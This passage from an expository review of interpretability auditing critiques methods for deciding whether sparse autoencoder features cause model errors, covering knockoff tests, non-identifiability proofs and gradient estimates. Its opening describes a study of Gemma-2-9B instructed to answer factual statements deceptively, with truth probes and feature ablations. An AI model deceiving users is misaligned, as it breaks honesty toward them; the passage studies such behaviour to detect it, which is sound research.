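Single features may be too weak to change an answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, removed up to 126 features at once from Gemma-2-9B while it judged factual statements under instructions to answer deceptively. They ranked features by how closely they aligned with an existing probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. A second ranking used how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

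Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The order was the same on held-out statements, but the gap was narrower, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

These effects are large enough to establish that the shared features influence the model's answers. But removing 16 shared features did not improve accuracy on a set of 800 statements. It made the model more inclined to answer "false" whether or not the statement was true, changing 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only four from "false" to "true".

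### Fake copies as a control for false discoveries

Nourbakhsh and colleagues' rules for ranking features do not limit the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to limit it with model-X knockoffs. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) developed this method in *Panning for Gold* for problems such as finding the genetic variants linked to a disease, where variables can outnumber patients.

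A knockoff is a fake copy of a feature. The auditor generates it from the features alone, so it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide. It must also mimic the original's relationships with the other features. Suppose a feature for "excellent" predicts positive film reviews, and a harmless feature for "film" often occurs alongside it. The "film" feature will then also be correlated with positive reviews. A shuffled copy of it would lose this correlation, wrongly making the original look important by comparison, whereas a knockoff keeps it.

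The test works as follows:

1. Generate a knockoff of every feature.
2. Train one model to predict the outcome from all the features and all the knockoffs.
3. For each feature, calculate W = |β| − |β̃|, where β is the feature's weight in the model and β̃ is its knockoff's.
4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is no greater than the target rate q.
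5. Report the features with W ≥ t.

A harmless feature is as likely to lose to its copy by a given amount as to beat it by that amount, so the number of clear losses gives an estimate of how many clear wins are due to chance. If 40 features beat their copies by at least t and 3 lose by at least t, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 3) / 40, or 10%. Because of the added 1, an audit with a 10% target reports either no features or at least ten. An auditor looking for two or three faulty features would need a different method.

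Enkhbayar applied this procedure to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative. Of the 32,768 features in the model's autoencoder, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. With q set to 10%, the procedure selected 129 of these, all with W of at least 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features can have W of −0.158 or lower.

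The paper concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The second figure does not follow, because a feature may fail the test for lack of data. The signs of W suggest that more than 25% do carry information. If features with no signal score above and below their copies equally often, the 332 features with a positive W and the 180 others imply that at least about 150 features, or 30%, carry some signal. The paper also calls the features with the most negative W misleading, but some features with no signal will score below their copies by chance, and the method relies on this.

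A more serious problem is how he made the copies. The guarantee requires knowing the features' distribution. Enkhbayar matched their averages and covariances and treated them as normally distributed, but sparse autoencoder features are zero most of the time and never negative. One of his top features was active in only 5.2% of sentences, so a normally distributed copy would hardly resemble it. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, prove that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to errors in the assumed distribution. They also cite examples where matching only averages and covariances fails to control the rate when extreme values are common. The true rate among the 129 features could therefore be above 10%.

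### What pre-selection by activation strength leaves out

Keeping only the 512 strongest features made the calculation possible, because estimating the covariances reliably requires more sentences than features. It also excluded 98.4% of the features before any test. The selection did not use sentiment labels, so it did not favour features that happened to match them, and in this respect it resembles sorting slices by size.

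The filter, however, favours common features over rare ones. A feature that activates at strength 1 in two-thirds of sentences has an average activation of 0.67, while one that activates at strength 5 in 1% of sentences has an average of 0.05, even if it predicts the outcome perfectly whenever it is active. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the filter may miss rare but important features. This is a serious problem for an audit of hidden subgroups, because a small subgroup is likely to activate features that are rare in the data as a whole.

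Pre-selection also changes what a discovery means. Barber and colleagues define a harmless feature as one that adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. Here, "all the other features" covers only the 511 others that pre-selection kept. If the feature that matters was among the 32,256 discarded, a related feature can pass the test in its place.

Enkhbayar tested whether features predict the sentiment of the text, not whether the model makes a mistake. An auditor could use right and wrong answers as the outcome, but this would still show only an association. Enkhbayar notes that his method does not establish cause.

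### Why observed activations cannot settle the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observed activations and outputs generally do not determine what happens when someone changes a feature. Better statistics would therefore not establish whether a feature causes the errors it predicts.

A model with two internal numbers, x and y, illustrates why. In every prompt that the auditor has, y equals 1. Here are three possible rules for the output:

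| Rule | Output when x = 0, y = 1 | Output when x = 2, y = 1 | Effect of setting y to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0 | 6 | None |
| 3x + 5(y − 1) | 0 | 6 | Falls by 5 |
| 3x − 5(y − 1) | 0 | 6 | Rises by 5 |

All three rules give the same output on every observed prompt, so any correlation, probe or significance test would give the same result for each. But changing y has a different effect under each rule. Replacing 5 with other numbers can produce an effect of any size, positive or negative. The general proof extends this to many dimensions by adding a term to the model's response that is zero on all observed activations but nonzero along the direction of the edit.

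The same problem arises when two numbers always move together, so it is not limited to constants like y, which an audit might never select because they cannot predict anything. Suppose instead that x and y vary but are equal in every prompt. The output could then be x or it could be y. A probe that reads x has a slope of 1 either way, but raising x alone by 1 changes the output by 1 if the output is x and has no effect if it is y.

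Edits to real models are closer to this second example. Guo and colleagues compared prompts that had the same answer and length, in groups of at most 11. The differences among 11 prompts span at most ten directions, while Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations for each token. For a typical selected feature, more than 99.9% of the length of the edit lay outside the observed directions. More varied prompts would span more directions, so observation might still help. The result assumes that the auditor allows for responses that differ by such added terms.

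Someone with access to the model can calculate the missing information. The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each activation. Multiplying it by the edit and averaging over prompts gives an estimate of the effect:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where H is the list of activations, Δ(H) is the edit and ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output F. One backward pass through the network per prompt is enough.

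### Predicting the direction of the effect

Guo and colleagues tested this on four models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects on another 1,755. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the right answer, excluding cases where removal had no effect.

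| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probes did worse than chance because they read only the last token. If a feature is active earlier in the prompt but not at the last token, the probe predicts no change, which counts as a miss. When the team made small edits at the last token, the probes predicted the correct sign of the effect for 50% to 79% of features, depending on the model, while the gradient gave the correct sign for all 380. The probes also overestimated the size of the effect, typically by a factor of about 130 to 400.

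Probes that averaged over the whole prompt rarely predicted zero, but their predictions still disagreed with the gradient's sign in 16% to 54% of cases. Choosing better inputs for the probes therefore fixes only part of the problem.

Estimating an edit's effect from the gradient also has limits, because the output may not keep changing at the same rate throughout the edit. The estimate worked well for most features when the team added an amount equal to the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that amount, the estimate for most features was off by more than half its own size.

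### Association, correction and cause

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The team had tested which features predicted the probability of the right answer in this kind of task, and 39 passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability of "Turkish" only to 35.3%, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%. The example illustrates that a higher-ranked predictor can have less effect on the answer than a lower-ranked one, but the team chose it after seeing the overall results, so it does not measure how common this is.

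An auditor may find that a feature differs between right and wrong answers in the data they collected. If the difference passes a multiple-testing correction, chance is an unlikely explanation, provided the correction's assumptions hold. The feature can still differ without causing the errors, because it tracks the format, the difficulty of the question or another feature that causes them. To support the claim that the feature causes the errors, the auditor has to change it or calculate the effect of changing it.

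Showing that a feature influences the output is not enough to show that it causes the errors it predicts. The features selected by Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed some answers, but changing them in the question and options corrected 35 answers and spoiled 36. To blame a feature for a failure, an auditor should find that changing it corrects more answers than it spoils, across templates and answer orders. With 55 features to test, these experiments also need a correction for multiple testing.
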